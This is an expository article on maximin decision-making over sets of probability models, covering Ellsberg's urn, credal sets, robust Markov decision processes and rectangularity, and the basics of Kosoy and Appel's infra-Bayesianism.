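# Infra-Bayesianism and robust reinforcement learning: maximin decisions over sets of models and their dependence on the reward function

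## Sets of models and the maximin rule

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn to act from the observations and rewards that follow their actions. Most of the theory assumes that the agent can assign a probability to everything that might follow from its actions. Robust reinforcement learning drops this assumption, as does infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed with AI safety in mind. In both, the agent holds a set of probability models instead of one. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any model in the set, and it chooses the policy for which this value is highest. Which model is worst depends on the reward function, so an agent given a different reward function may in effect act on a different model of the world. This looks odd to anyone who thinks of learning about the world as separate from having goals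 in it.

### Agents, policies and rewards

At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. An environment is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and returns probabilities for the next observation. A policy is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action, or probabilities over actions. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each observation, given what came before.

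The running example in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* is a bird with three levers, each of which releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird cannot see. A reward function scores what happens, here 1 for seeds and 0 for no seeds. Always pressing lever 3 is a poor policy. A better policy tracks how often each lever has released seeds, presses the lever with the best record two times in three, and otherwise presses a lever at random.

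The bird does not know how long it will live, so later seeds count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and r₁, r₂, r₃ for the rewards at successive steps, the total is

(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1 if each reward is between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 makes the agent patient. V(π, m) is the expected value of this total when the agent follows policy π in environment m. An agent that knew m would only have to find the π that maximizes V(π, m).

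A Bayesian agent does not know m. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which is an environment, and a prior that gives each hypothesis a weight. Suppose that under one hypothesis, going left at the first step brings a reward of 1 forever and going right brings 0 forever, and that under the other hypothesis the directions are reversed. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the agent can average the two hypotheses into a single environment in which going left brings the reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and going right brings it with probability 0.6. It therefore goes right, with an expected reward of 0.6 per step. It learns which hypothesis was true from its first observation, but in this example that is too late to affect its rewards. A Bayesian agent can average any number of hypotheses in this way, so it always acts on one predictive distribution.

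### When no hypothesis is true

Learning theorists call a setting realizable if the agent's prior gives the true environment any weight above zero. In that case, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins on the merging of opinions shows that a Bayesian agent's predictions come to match the true environment's probabilities along the course that its policy takes. Its beliefs about what would have happened under other policies may stay wrong. In a non-realizable setting, the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses, so the theorem does not apply. Bayes's rule can only shift weight among hypotheses that started with some, and the weight drifts towards whichever have fitted best so far.

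Leaving the true environment out of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses sometimes does little harm. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that watches coin flips, assumes they are independent with a fixed bias, and considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, the agent's prediction settles near 1/2. It misses the pattern, but no fixed bias would do better. The agent does much worse if the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After seven flips it has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next eight flips are tails. After 31 flips the probability is 2/3 again, and the next 32 flips are tails. More data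 doesn't fix this, because each run is longer than all the earlier ones combined.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy allows that a Bayesian agent with a false prior can still have provable guarantees if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. She thinks realistic environments do not do so on any timescale that matters. She also argues that the truth will nearly always lie outside the prior. An agent must be able to compute with its hypotheses, so each one is computationally simpler than the agent, but a world that contains the agent is not simpler than the agent. The agent therefore cannot hold an exact model of its own world. Trying to build one can also lead to paradox, since an agent that reads a prediction of its own action may do the opposite.

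In a comment under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a reader objects that a learner can sometimes learn that a hypothesis is true without simulating it. Suppose a hidden function assigns a number to each network of points, and that number is either the size of the largest group in which all points are linked to one another or the size of the largest group in which none are. No known efficient method computes either function in general. But the learner can tell them apart by submitting a network of n points with every possible link, because the answer is n in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply concedes this but calls such cases contrived, and denies that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the real universe. That denial is a judgement of plausibility rather than a proof, though it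 is hard to think of such a class.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Economists call these layers of ignorance risk, ambiguity and misspecification. Risk is uncertainty when the probabilities are known, as with a fair die. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) defines ambiguity as uncertainty about which member of a set of probability distributions is correct, assuming that one of them is, and misspecification as the possibility that the correct distribution lies outside the set. Ambiguity is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. A Bayesian agent recognises only risk, because its prior assigns probabilities to the hypotheses it is unsure about.

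Ambiguity can remain no matter how much data is available. Epstein and Seo (2014), in *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, describe a government that must decide whether to build a large or a small airport. Its choice depends on which of two airlines will enter the market, and the game that the airlines play can have several equilibria. The government has no theory of how the airlines select one, and the selection may differ from market to market. It can learn about costs and demand from past markets, but it has no reason to expect to learn about selection from them. By contrast, a standard Bayesian with one prior over a fixed law that governs every market is certain in advance that enough data will reveal the law.

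A set of models represents ambiguity directly, but it helps against misspecification only if it is wide enough to include the true one. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis aims for that width by leaving parts of the environment unspecified. Other theorists treat ambiguity and misspecification separately. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) describes decision makers who posit a set of models but fear that none of them is correct. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, distinguish doubt about how to weight a family of models from doubt about the models themselves.

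*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the standard example of ambiguity. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the bettor does not know. The probability p of drawing black may lie anywhere in [0, 2/3], and yellow has probability 2/3 − p. Each bet pays 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise.

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each choice seems sensible, yet no single probability p of drawing black is consistent with both. Preferring red to black requires 1/3 > p. "Black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 and "red or yellow" with probability 1 − p, so the second preference requires 2/3 > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice rule out this pattern, but Savage was among those who stuck to such choices when Ellsberg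 tested them.

### Credal sets and the worst expected value

A credal set is a set C of probability distributions that is closed, meaning that it contains its own limit points, and convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. When there are only two possible outcomes a distribution is just a number, and a credal set is an interval, for example every probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.45. For any numerical quantity f, such as the payoff of a bet, the lower expectation is its smallest expected value over the set:

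L(f) = min over P in C of E_P[f]

Here E_P[f] is the expected value of f under the distribution P. Requiring convexity changes no decision. The expected value of f under a mixture lies between its expected values under the distributions being mixed, so adding mixtures to a set cannot lower the minimum. If C has a single member, L(f) is the ordinary expectation, so the Bayesian agent is a special case.

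For the four bets on the urn, the credal set contains one distribution for each p in [0, 2/3].

| Bet wins on | Expected payoff | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3, at every p |
| black | p | 0, at p = 0 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3, at every p |
| red or yellow | 1 − p | 1/3, at p = 2/3 |

Someone who ranks bets by lower expectation prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as Ellsberg's subjects did. These preferences depend on taking the minimum over expected values. Ranking the bets by their worst outcomes alone would make all four equal, since each might pay nothing.

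The maximin rule applies the same idea to policies. Given a set M of environments, the agent chooses the policy π that makes

min over m in M of V(π, m)

as large as possible. The environment that attains the minimum for a given policy is that policy's worst-case model. If the true environment belongs to M, the agent's expected reward is at least this minimum, whichever member is the true one. A larger M makes the condition easier to satisfy but can only lower the guaranteed amount, so an agent that admits every conceivable environment may end up with a guarantee that is worth nothing.

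*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a betting game to illustrate a possible benefit of the maximin rule. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of a "yes". Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and the players, picks one question to ask. A player may refuse to bet, or may answer and gain $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, so he expects an even chance of being right and bets. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. In all other cases Omega can ask one that he gets wrong, so his expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 a round. Ingrid, who follows the maximin rule, has a credal set containing every way in which Omega might select the question. Whatever answers she plans to give, betting has a negative expected payoff under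 some member of the set. Refusing is worth 0 under every member, so she refuses. Bob could also avoid the loss, but only by dropping his assumption that his answer doesn't influence the truth, which would give him a strange theory of cause and effect.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who framed it as minimising the greatest expected loss. In a 1950 book he called it reasonable, in general, when the experimenter has no prior distribution or does not know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) later made an axiomatic case for the rule in the working paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published as Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989). They start from preferences over acts, such as bets on the urn. An act assigns an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, to each possible state of the world.

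Most of their axioms are familiar. The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive. If it prefers f to g and g to h, then some lottery between f and h is better than g and another is worse. An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. The agent is also not indifferent between all acts.

Two further axioms depart from Savage's tradition, and the urn shows why they are needed. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, so the maximin agent is indifferent between them. If a fair coin decides which bet the agent holds, the chance of winning is ½p + ½(2/3 − p) = 1/3, whatever the urn contains. The mixture is a hedge, and the agent prefers it to either bet alone. This preference violates the usual independence axiom, which requires that mixing two acts with any common third act leave their ranking unchanged.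 Here, mixing both bets with the bet on yellow breaks the tie between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the axiom to certainty-independence, which applies only when the third act has the same value in every state and so cannot serve as a hedge. Their other axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good acts be at least as good as either.

An agent satisfies all these axioms exactly when it ranks acts by the lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of probability distributions. The set is unique, and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit. The theorem concerns a single choice and does not by itself specify how the agent should revise the set when it learns something.

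How far this justifies the maximin rule depends largely on uncertainty aversion. A minority of Ellsberg's subjects had the opposite preferences, choosing black over red and "red or yellow" over "black or yellow". No credal set yields those choices under maximin, since its smallest p would have to be above 1/3 and its largest below 1/3. Ellsberg regarded these people as no less reasonable than the majority. Ignorance of the probabilities therefore commits an agent to planning for the worst only if the agent is also averse to uncertainty.

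### A choice between two actions

The urn has its prizes built in. To see what happens when the rewards vary, it helps to have a simpler problem in which they are free. An agent chooses once between two actions. Action A yields outcome x with probability θ and otherwise outcome y, and the agent knows only that θ lies in [0.2, 0.8]. Action B always yields outcome z. If the same letters also stand for the rewards of the outcomes, the expected reward of A is

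θx + (1 − θ)y

This is a straight line in θ, so its lowest value falls at one end of the interval, at 0.2 or at 0.8.

Suppose x = 10, y = 0 and z = 3. The expected reward of A then ranges from 2 to 8. Its lower expectation is 2, which is less than 3, so the maximin agent takes B. A Bayesian who spreads its belief evenly over the interval has an average θ of 0.5, so it values A at 5 and takes A. Compared with taking A, the maximin agent's choice loses 5 units of expected reward if θ is 0.8 and gains 1 if θ is 0.2. The maximin agent would switch to A only if z fell below 2, whereas the Bayesian would choose A until z rose above 5.

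## Robust Markov decision processes

The agent in that example chose only once. Most actions also affect which choices come later, so the value of a plan may depend on hundreds of uncertain probabilities like θ. Robust Markov decision processes extend the maximin rule to such problems. If the set of models has a certain independence property, these problems are not much harder to solve than ones with known probabilities.

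A Markov decision process, or MDP, has a set of states and a set of actions. An agent that takes action a in state s receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with a probability p(s′) that depends only on s and a. V(s) is the expected discounted reward from s onwards under the best policy. (Formulas for MDPs usually omit the factor 1 − γ used earlier, which rescales every total equally and so makes no difference to the choice of policy.) What follows after s′ is a problem of the same kind, so the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

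V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states. An agent that takes a maximizing action in every state follows an optimal policy.

In practice, the transition probabilities are estimated from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warned that the optimal policy can be very sensitive to errors in these estimates. A robust MDP therefore replaces each distribution p with a closed set P(s, a) of distributions, any of which might be the true one.

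### The robust Bellman equation

With these sets in place, the equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′)]

It is convenient to imagine an opponent, usually called nature, who sees the agent's policy and picks the distributions that are worst for it.

The derivation works backwards from the last step of a problem with finitely many steps. A model of the environment consists of a distribution p for the current step and a collection q of distributions for all later steps. Let W(s′, q) be the expected reward from s′ onwards. After action a, nature has to minimize

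r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)W(s′, q)

over p and q together. Suppose that every p can be combined with every q. The weights p(s′) are never negative, so nature can first make each W(s′, q) as small as possible, which turns it into the worst-case value of s′. Only the minimum over p is left. The agent's later decisions separate in the same way, since what it does after reaching s′ affects only the term for s′. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives the robust equation. In the discounted problem with no last step, rewards far in the future count for almost nothing, and the same equation holds.

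Two groups arrived at this equation independently. Iyengar (2002) gave the derivation above in a technical report, *Robust dynamic programming*, later published as Iyengar (2005). Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) presented the equation in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, which grew out of work on routing aircraft. Iyengar complained that an early version of their work stated the recursion without proving that it gives the value of the best robust policy. Satia and Lave had already studied uncertain transition probabilities in 1973, but their methods needed at least ten times as much computation as solving an ordinary MDP, and they did not explain where the sets should come from.

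Evaluating the right-hand side once, for one state, is called a backup. Suppose that an action brings a reward of 1 and leads to one of two states, with values 10 and 0. The estimated probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), but nature may move up to 0.2 of the probability from one state to the other. It moves 0.2 to the worse state, which gives (0.3, 0.7). With γ = 0.9, the two calculations are

estimate: 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 5.5

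worst case: 1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0) = 3.7

If a second action gives the same reward and always leads to a state with value 4, it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. An agent that trusts the estimate takes the first action, while a robust agent takes the second. If the next-state values were 0 and 10 instead, the first action's worst-case transition probabilities would be (0.7, 0.3). The worst-case transition therefore depends on the values, which in turn depend on the rewards.

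### Value iteration

The equation has V on both sides, so value iteration solves it by repeated backups, starting from any guess, such as 0 for every state. For each state and action, a backup finds the distribution in P(s, a) that is worst given the current guess and computes the resulting value. The best action's value becomes the new guess for that state. The backups stop when the guesses hardly change.

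If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, their averages under a single distribution p also differ by at most d. The same bound holds for the lowest averages over the same set of distributions, and for the best results over the same actions. Multiplying by γ then reduces the gap to at most γd. A backup leaves the true solution unchanged, so each round multiplies a guess's largest error by at most γ. There cannot be a second solution, because a backup would have to shrink the distance between the two solutions while leaving both unchanged. With γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its starting size within 44 rounds.

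Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step while it runs, and at each step it breaks down for good with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. The worst case is 0.2, so with a discount factor of 0.9, each round of value iteration replaces the estimate v of the running machine's value with 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × v. Starting from 0, the estimates are 1, 1.72, 2.24 and 2.61, and they approach 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.57.

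The only extra work compared with an ordinary MDP is finding the worst distribution. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives simple procedures for doing this with two common kinds of set. If nature may move a fixed amount of probability, it moves that amount from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. If each probability has its own lower and upper bound, nature starts with every probability at its lower bound and assigns the remainder to the least valuable states first, up to their upper bounds. The usual linear program for an MDP doesn't carry over, however, because its robust counterpart is not convex.

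### Rectangularity

The derivation assumed that nature can combine any distribution for the current step with any distributions for later ones. This property is called rectangularity, a term Iyengar took from the economists Epstein and Schneider. A set of models is (s, a)-rectangular if it contains every model formed by picking one distribution from each P(s, a). The name fits because a rectangle contains every combination of a permitted horizontal coordinate and a permitted vertical one.

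Without this property, the robust Bellman equation can give the wrong answer. For example, suppose an undiscounted task has two steps. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability θ and the second gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − θ, where θ is the same unknown number in [0.2, 0.8]. The expected total is 1 for every θ, but the equation uses θ = 0.2 for the first step and θ = 0.8 for the second, and gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. An agent relying on this value would wrongly choose a guaranteed reward of 0.7 instead. Similarly, a drone that flies out and back in a steady wind cannot have a headwind both ways, but a rectangular set allows it. The equation gives the value for the smallest (s, a)-rectangular set that contains the original one, which is a valid guarantee but may be much too low.

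The machine's breakdown probability is unknown but fixed. Iyengar showed that, for (s, a)-rectangular sets, letting nature change it from one step to the next does not change the best guaranteed value. Once the agent has chosen an action for each state, nature faces an MDP of its own, in which it chooses distributions to minimize the agent's reward. Like any MDP, this one has an optimal policy that always makes the same choice in the same state.

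*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) studies a weaker condition called s-rectangularity, which requires independence between states but allows links between the actions available in one state. Nature then fixes the distributions for all actions in a state without seeing which one the agent takes. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, two actions each lead to an outcome worth either 50 or 100. The first action yields 50 with probability x and the second yields 50 with probability 1 − x, where x lies in [0.1, 0.9]. Either action alone guarantees an expected value of only 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55. Tossing a fair coin between them guarantees 75, because the chance of getting 100 is then one half whatever x is. The coin is a hedge, like the one between bets on black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn. Such a hedge doesn't help with an (s, a)-rectangular set, because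 nature can make each action as bad as possible separately.

Having to hedge makes each backup harder to compute. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) handles sets in which nature has one budget for distorting all the actions in a state. The algorithm tries a value for the state and calculates how much of the budget nature would need to push each action down to that value, then raises or lowers the trial value, halving the remaining range each time.

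If an s-rectangular set is also closed and convex, it contains a model that is worst for every policy that is optimal from all starting points. Grand-Clément (2026) proves this in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* and shows that each of these policies is also optimal for an ordinary agent that is certain of that model. But a policy that is optimal for the ordinary agent may not be optimal for the robust agent. In the example with the two actions, the model is x = 0.5. An agent that believed it would value both actions at 75, so it might always take the first, which guarantees only 55.

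### Memory and computational hardness

A robust agent may also need to remember what has happened. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent returns to the same junction every second step. Under one model, going left leads to a reward of 1 and going right leads to nothing, and under the other it is the reverse. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin at each visit. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees a discounted total of about 2.37. An agent with memory can toss a coin on the first visit, see which way leads to the reward, and go that way from then on, which guarantees about 4.29.

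The set in this example is s-rectangular, since the two models differ only at the junction, but it isn't convex. Suppose it also contained a model for every intermediate probability that left is the rewarded direction. At a probability of one half, each visit is a new coin toss, so the agent learns nothing from past visits and the guarantee falls back to 2.37. The earlier point that adding mixtures to a credal set changes no decision still holds. Mixing the two environments means tossing one coin at the start to decide which is real, and the agent can still learn how it landed, whereas the intermediate probabilities add environments that toss a new coin at every visit.

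For convex s-rectangular sets, then, the agent can guarantee as much without learning from its past as with it. Where one unknown probability affects several states, an observation in one state can be informative about another, and the best policy may need both memory and randomization. The best action in one state can also depend on what might have happened elsewhere. Suppose an agent will act once, in state X or state Y with equal chances, and an unknown p in [0, 1] affects both. In X its best action has an expected reward of 1 − p. In Y it can take 0 for certain or a gamble with an expected reward of 2p − 1. An agent that starts in Y for certain should refuse the gamble, which might be worth −1. But an agent that plans before it knows where it will start should gamble half the time if it lands in Y. Its expected reward is then

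½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = ¼

for every p, whereas a plan to refuse guarantees nothing if p = 1. Grand-Clément uses this case to show that no single policy need be best for every starting distribution. The same conflict between plans made before and after an observation arises when an agent updates a set of beliefs.

Wiesemann and colleagues worked out which policies suffice and how hard it is to compute a given policy's worst-case value. Suilen and colleagues summarize the results for convex sets and discounted rewards as follows.

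| Set of models | Policies that suffice | Evaluating a policy |
|---|---|---|
| (s, a)-rectangular | One fixed action per state | Polynomial time |
| s-rectangular | Fixed probabilities over actions in each state | Polynomial time |
| Not rectangular | Randomized, may depend on the whole history | NP-hard |

If a problem is NP-hard, no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors, in which the agent has no choices at all. It travels between n towns on one-way roads, starts at home and earns 1 whenever it is there. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as those of the roads out do. Nature therefore can't choose each town's probabilities independently, and the average time between visits home is at most n steps. The discounted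 reward is lowest if the agent returns after exactly n steps every time, and nature can arrange that only if some route visits every town once before returning home. Deciding whether such a route exists is a classic NP-hard problem, and finding the worst-case reward would solve it.

### Choosing the set

Most sets in use contain all distributions that are close enough to an estimate. The simplest put an interval around each probability. A total-variation ball limits how much probability nature may move in total, as in the backup with 0.2. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball limits the divergence

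Σ p(s′) ln(p(s′)/p̂(s′))

where p̂ is the estimate. In the backup example, a KL ball with a radius of about 0.082 has the same worst case, (0.3, 0.7). This kind of ball never gives any probability to a state that the estimate rules out, which is a drawback if the data are too few to have shown every possibility. A Wasserstein ball counts both how much probability moves and how far. It suits problems in which some states resemble each other, because it lets nature replace an observed outcome with a similar one that the agent has never seen. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that for KL bounds the robust recursion has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one.

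Data can determine the size of the set. Suilen and colleagues describe using Hoeffding's inequality to turn a number of observations into a confidence interval. With two possible next states and n observations, the 95% margin is √(ln 40 / 2n), so a margin of 0.2 requires 47 observations. After 1,000 observations the margin is about 0.043, and if the estimate is still one half, the worst-case value in the backup example rises from 3.7 to 5.1. An agent with many states needs more data because all its intervals must hold at once. For 1,000 pairs of states and actions, a simple bound requires 133 observations of each pair for the same margin of 0.2. If the set contains the true model with 95% probability, then with at least that probability the policy's true expected reward is no lower than the worst-case value the agent computed.

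A set that is too large makes the agent give up rewards it could have had. Suppose the machine's true breakdown probability is 0.1, so the machine is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, and someone makes a one-off offer of 4 for it. An owner who allows for probabilities up to 0.2 values it at about 3.57 and sells, losing 1.26. An owner who allows only for probabilities up to 0.15 values it at about 4.26 and keeps it. Rectangularity makes this worse because it lets every probability take its least favourable value at the same time. If two independent true probabilities each have a 2.5% chance of lying beyond the unfavourable end of their intervals, the chance that both do is 1 in 1,600, but the agent plans as if every probability were at that end.

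Researchers have tried to relax this. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* replaces the single set with nested sets, each with its own confidence level, so the agent can account for which models are more likely. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (2016) allows some links between states, which the agent tracks by adding information to the state. But Grand-Clément, Si and Wang found in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that existing alternatives to rectangular sets stay tractable only if rewards do not depend on the next state. When an agent's uncertainties are linked, a rectangular set therefore often gives a guarantee that is too low, while a set that represents the links often gives one that the agent can't compute.

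Robustness can still help when the agent's model is badly wrong. Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, tested this with small rovers that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained a model of the rover in stages, on data from random actions, and deliberately added a bias to the recorded positions. The robust agent considered every model within a KL ball around the trained one, with a radius that could differ between states and actions. It maximized the worst case of expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference pattern of behaviour. The comparison agent had a similar objective but used the trained model without allowing for errors in it. The robust agent reached the goal in all the experiments, at every stage of training, while the comparison agent crashed into obstacles except where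 the shortest path was clear.

Because the experimenters built in the bias, the test favours an agent designed to expect errors, and it provides little evidence about how much reward an agent loses by being cautious when its model is accurate. Both agents also looked only one step ahead, so the experiment doesn't test the conservatism that builds up when nature can choose the worst distribution at every step of a long plan.

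## How infra-Bayesian agents represent partial knowledge and choose

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave out whole parts of the environment, whereas a robust MDP needs a complete list of states and leaves only the transition probabilities open. Kosoy and Appel published the theory in 2020 as a series of posts. They wanted an agent that performs well in a world too complex for it to describe, as long as the world has some simple regularities that the agent can exploit. The first post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel wrote under the pen name Diffractor, credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems. The work belongs to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme in AI alignment. The notation of the original posts is now obsolete, and the developers recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to newcomers.

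### Hypotheses that leave things out

In the simplest version of the theory, a hypothesis Λ assigns to each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of probability distributions over infinite histories. Let U be the total discounted reward of a history. An agent with only this hypothesis chooses the π that makes

min over μ in Λ(π) of E_μ[U]

as large as possible. The usual way to construct Λ is to start with a set of environments, work out the distribution over histories that π produces in each, and add all mixtures and limit points. The hypothesis is true if the real environment's distribution belongs to Λ(π) for every π. In that case the minimum is guaranteed, even though the hypothesis may describe very little of the world.

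Suppose an agent guesses a sequence of bits one at a time and earns 1 for each correct guess. Its hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd-numbered bits might be coin flips, the output of a long computation, or the choices of an opponent who knows the agent's policy. All of these possibilities are in the credal set. The best policy guesses 0 at every even step. In the worst case all its odd guesses are wrong, so it guarantees

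(1 − γ)(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = γ/(1 + γ)

The guarantee is about 0.47 for γ = 0.9 and approaches ½ as γ approaches 1. If each even bit were instead independently 0 with probability 0.7, the guarantee would be 0.7 times as large.

The agent's guesses on odd bits don't affect the guarantee. If it were offered a sure reward of 0.1 to skip one of these guesses, it would always accept, even if every odd bit so far had been 1. A Bayesian agent that treats the odd bits as fair coin flips values each of these guesses at ½, which is too high if an opponent is choosing the bits.

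Some true regularities are useless to a maximin agent. A chess-playing agent that knows only that every position will be legal can't rank its moves, because any of them might lead to a legal position in which it is checkmated.

Diffractor argues for defining a hypothesis by its credal sets rather than by a set of environments, on the grounds that different sets of environments can amount to the same hypothesis. Suppose there are two actions and two outcomes, both numbered 0 and 1, and that one environment always yields outcome 0 while another always yields outcome 1. Adding a third environment, in which the outcome has the same number as the action, leaves the hypothesis unchanged, because an agent that takes action 0 sees what it would see in the first environment and an agent that takes action 1 sees what it would see in the second.

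This argument assumes that the agent doesn't randomize, and the theory uses only deterministic policies. An agent that wants to toss a coin has to find one in its environment, and that coin may be biased or predictable to an opponent. Hedging with a coin toss, as in one of the robust MDPs above, helps an infra-Bayesian agent only if its hypothesis includes a coin without these problems.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested the first working implementation of such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent chooses between two levers that give a reward of 1 with unknown probabilities. The probabilities may change at every step, but the first always lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, however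 often the first has given a reward in the past. It had a better worst case than the Bayesian agents it was compared with, but those agents started out certain of particular extreme probabilities. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also have pulled the second lever.

### Weights and constants

Credal sets are enough for an agent that chooses a policy at the start and keeps to it. An agent that wants to reconsider after an observation needs more information. The general theory therefore replaces each distribution with a pair (m, b), where m is an unnormalized measure, meaning that its total need not be 1, and b is a constant. If m is a probability distribution μ multiplied by a weight λ, the pair gives the reward U the value

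λE_μ[U] + b

and the agent considers the lowest value over all pairs in a set.

To see where the two numbers come from, suppose a fair coin decides which of two games an agent will play. The coin lands heads, so the tails game will never take place. The agent has two models. Under the first, its plan for the tails game would have earned an expected reward of 0.6, and under the second it would have earned nothing. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the models' distributions for what follows heads, the values of the whole plan, as seen from before the toss, are

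first model: ½E_μ₁[U] + 0.3

second model: ½E_μ₂[U] + 0

The infra-Bayesian update rule tracks both the weight λ, which is the probability of the branch the agent is on, and b, which is the expected reward from the branch it is not on. The agent needs b because the tails game affects which model is worse overall. Without b, the agent might see heads and abandon the plan it thought best before the toss.

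The rule also rescales the values so that a sure reward of 0 is worth 0 and a sure reward of 1 is worth 1. In the example, a sure 0 already has a lowest value of 0, but a sure 1 has a lowest value of ½, so the rule doubles every value. The agent then maximizes the smaller of E_μ₁[U] + 0.6 and E_μ₂[U]. The first model makes a difference only if its expected reward is more than 0.6 below the second's. If the agent had only the first model, rescaling would remove both the added 0.3 and the factor of ½, leaving E_μ₁[U], as in ordinary Bayesian conditioning.

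An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of pairs, rescaled in this way, that meets some further technical conditions. One condition is that the set contains every pair that could be added without lowering the value of any reward function, so two sets that always lead to the same decisions are the same set. The full theory also lets m be negative in places, as long as b is large enough that the pair's value is never below 0 for any reward between 0 and 1.

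An infradistribution can also be described without mentioning models. Let h(f) be the lowest value that the pairs give to a reward function f. If f never pays less than g, then h(f) is at least h(g). The function h is also concave, which means that

h(½f + ½g) ≥ ½h(f) + ½h(g)

Concavity is the preference for hedging seen in the example of Ellsberg's urn. A standard result in convex analysis, Legendre–Fenchel duality, shows that every continuous function with these properties and the right scale comes from exactly one infradistribution, given some technical conditions. An agent's belief is therefore equivalent to the values it would assign to all possible reward functions.

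A credal set makes a claim about the world, which is true if the real distribution belongs to the set. It is harder to say what makes a general infradistribution true. Consider an agent with $0.50 that can bet any part of it at even odds on whether a bit will be 0 or 1. Its infradistribution comes from two pairs, both with b = 0. One gives weight 3 to the bit certainly being 0, and the other gives weight 1 to its certainly being 1. If the agent bets x dollars on 1, the two values are

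3(0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x

The smaller of these two values is largest at x = 0.25, where both equal 0.75. An agent with an ordinary credal set never needs to bet only part of its money, because the worst-case value of betting on a given side is linear in the stake.

The agent gets $0.75 if the bit is 1 but only $0.25 if it is 0. A higher weight on a model therefore means the agent settles for a weaker guarantee if that model is true. Kosoy and Appel compare such a belief to a fuzzy set, to which a distribution can belong to some degree. One reader asked whether anything in reality determines the weights, or whether they are just a way to rationalize what the agent does. The comparison explains what a weight of 3 means, but not why an agent should start with 3 rather than 2. The question is easier to answer when the weights come from updating, because they then depend on the probabilities of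 the agent's observations.

### A prior over hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many hypotheses, Λ₁, Λ₂ and so on, and gives them prior weights ζ₁, ζ₂ and so on that add up to 1. It chooses the policy π that maximizes

Σ ζᵢ · (min over μ in Λᵢ(π) of E_μ[U])

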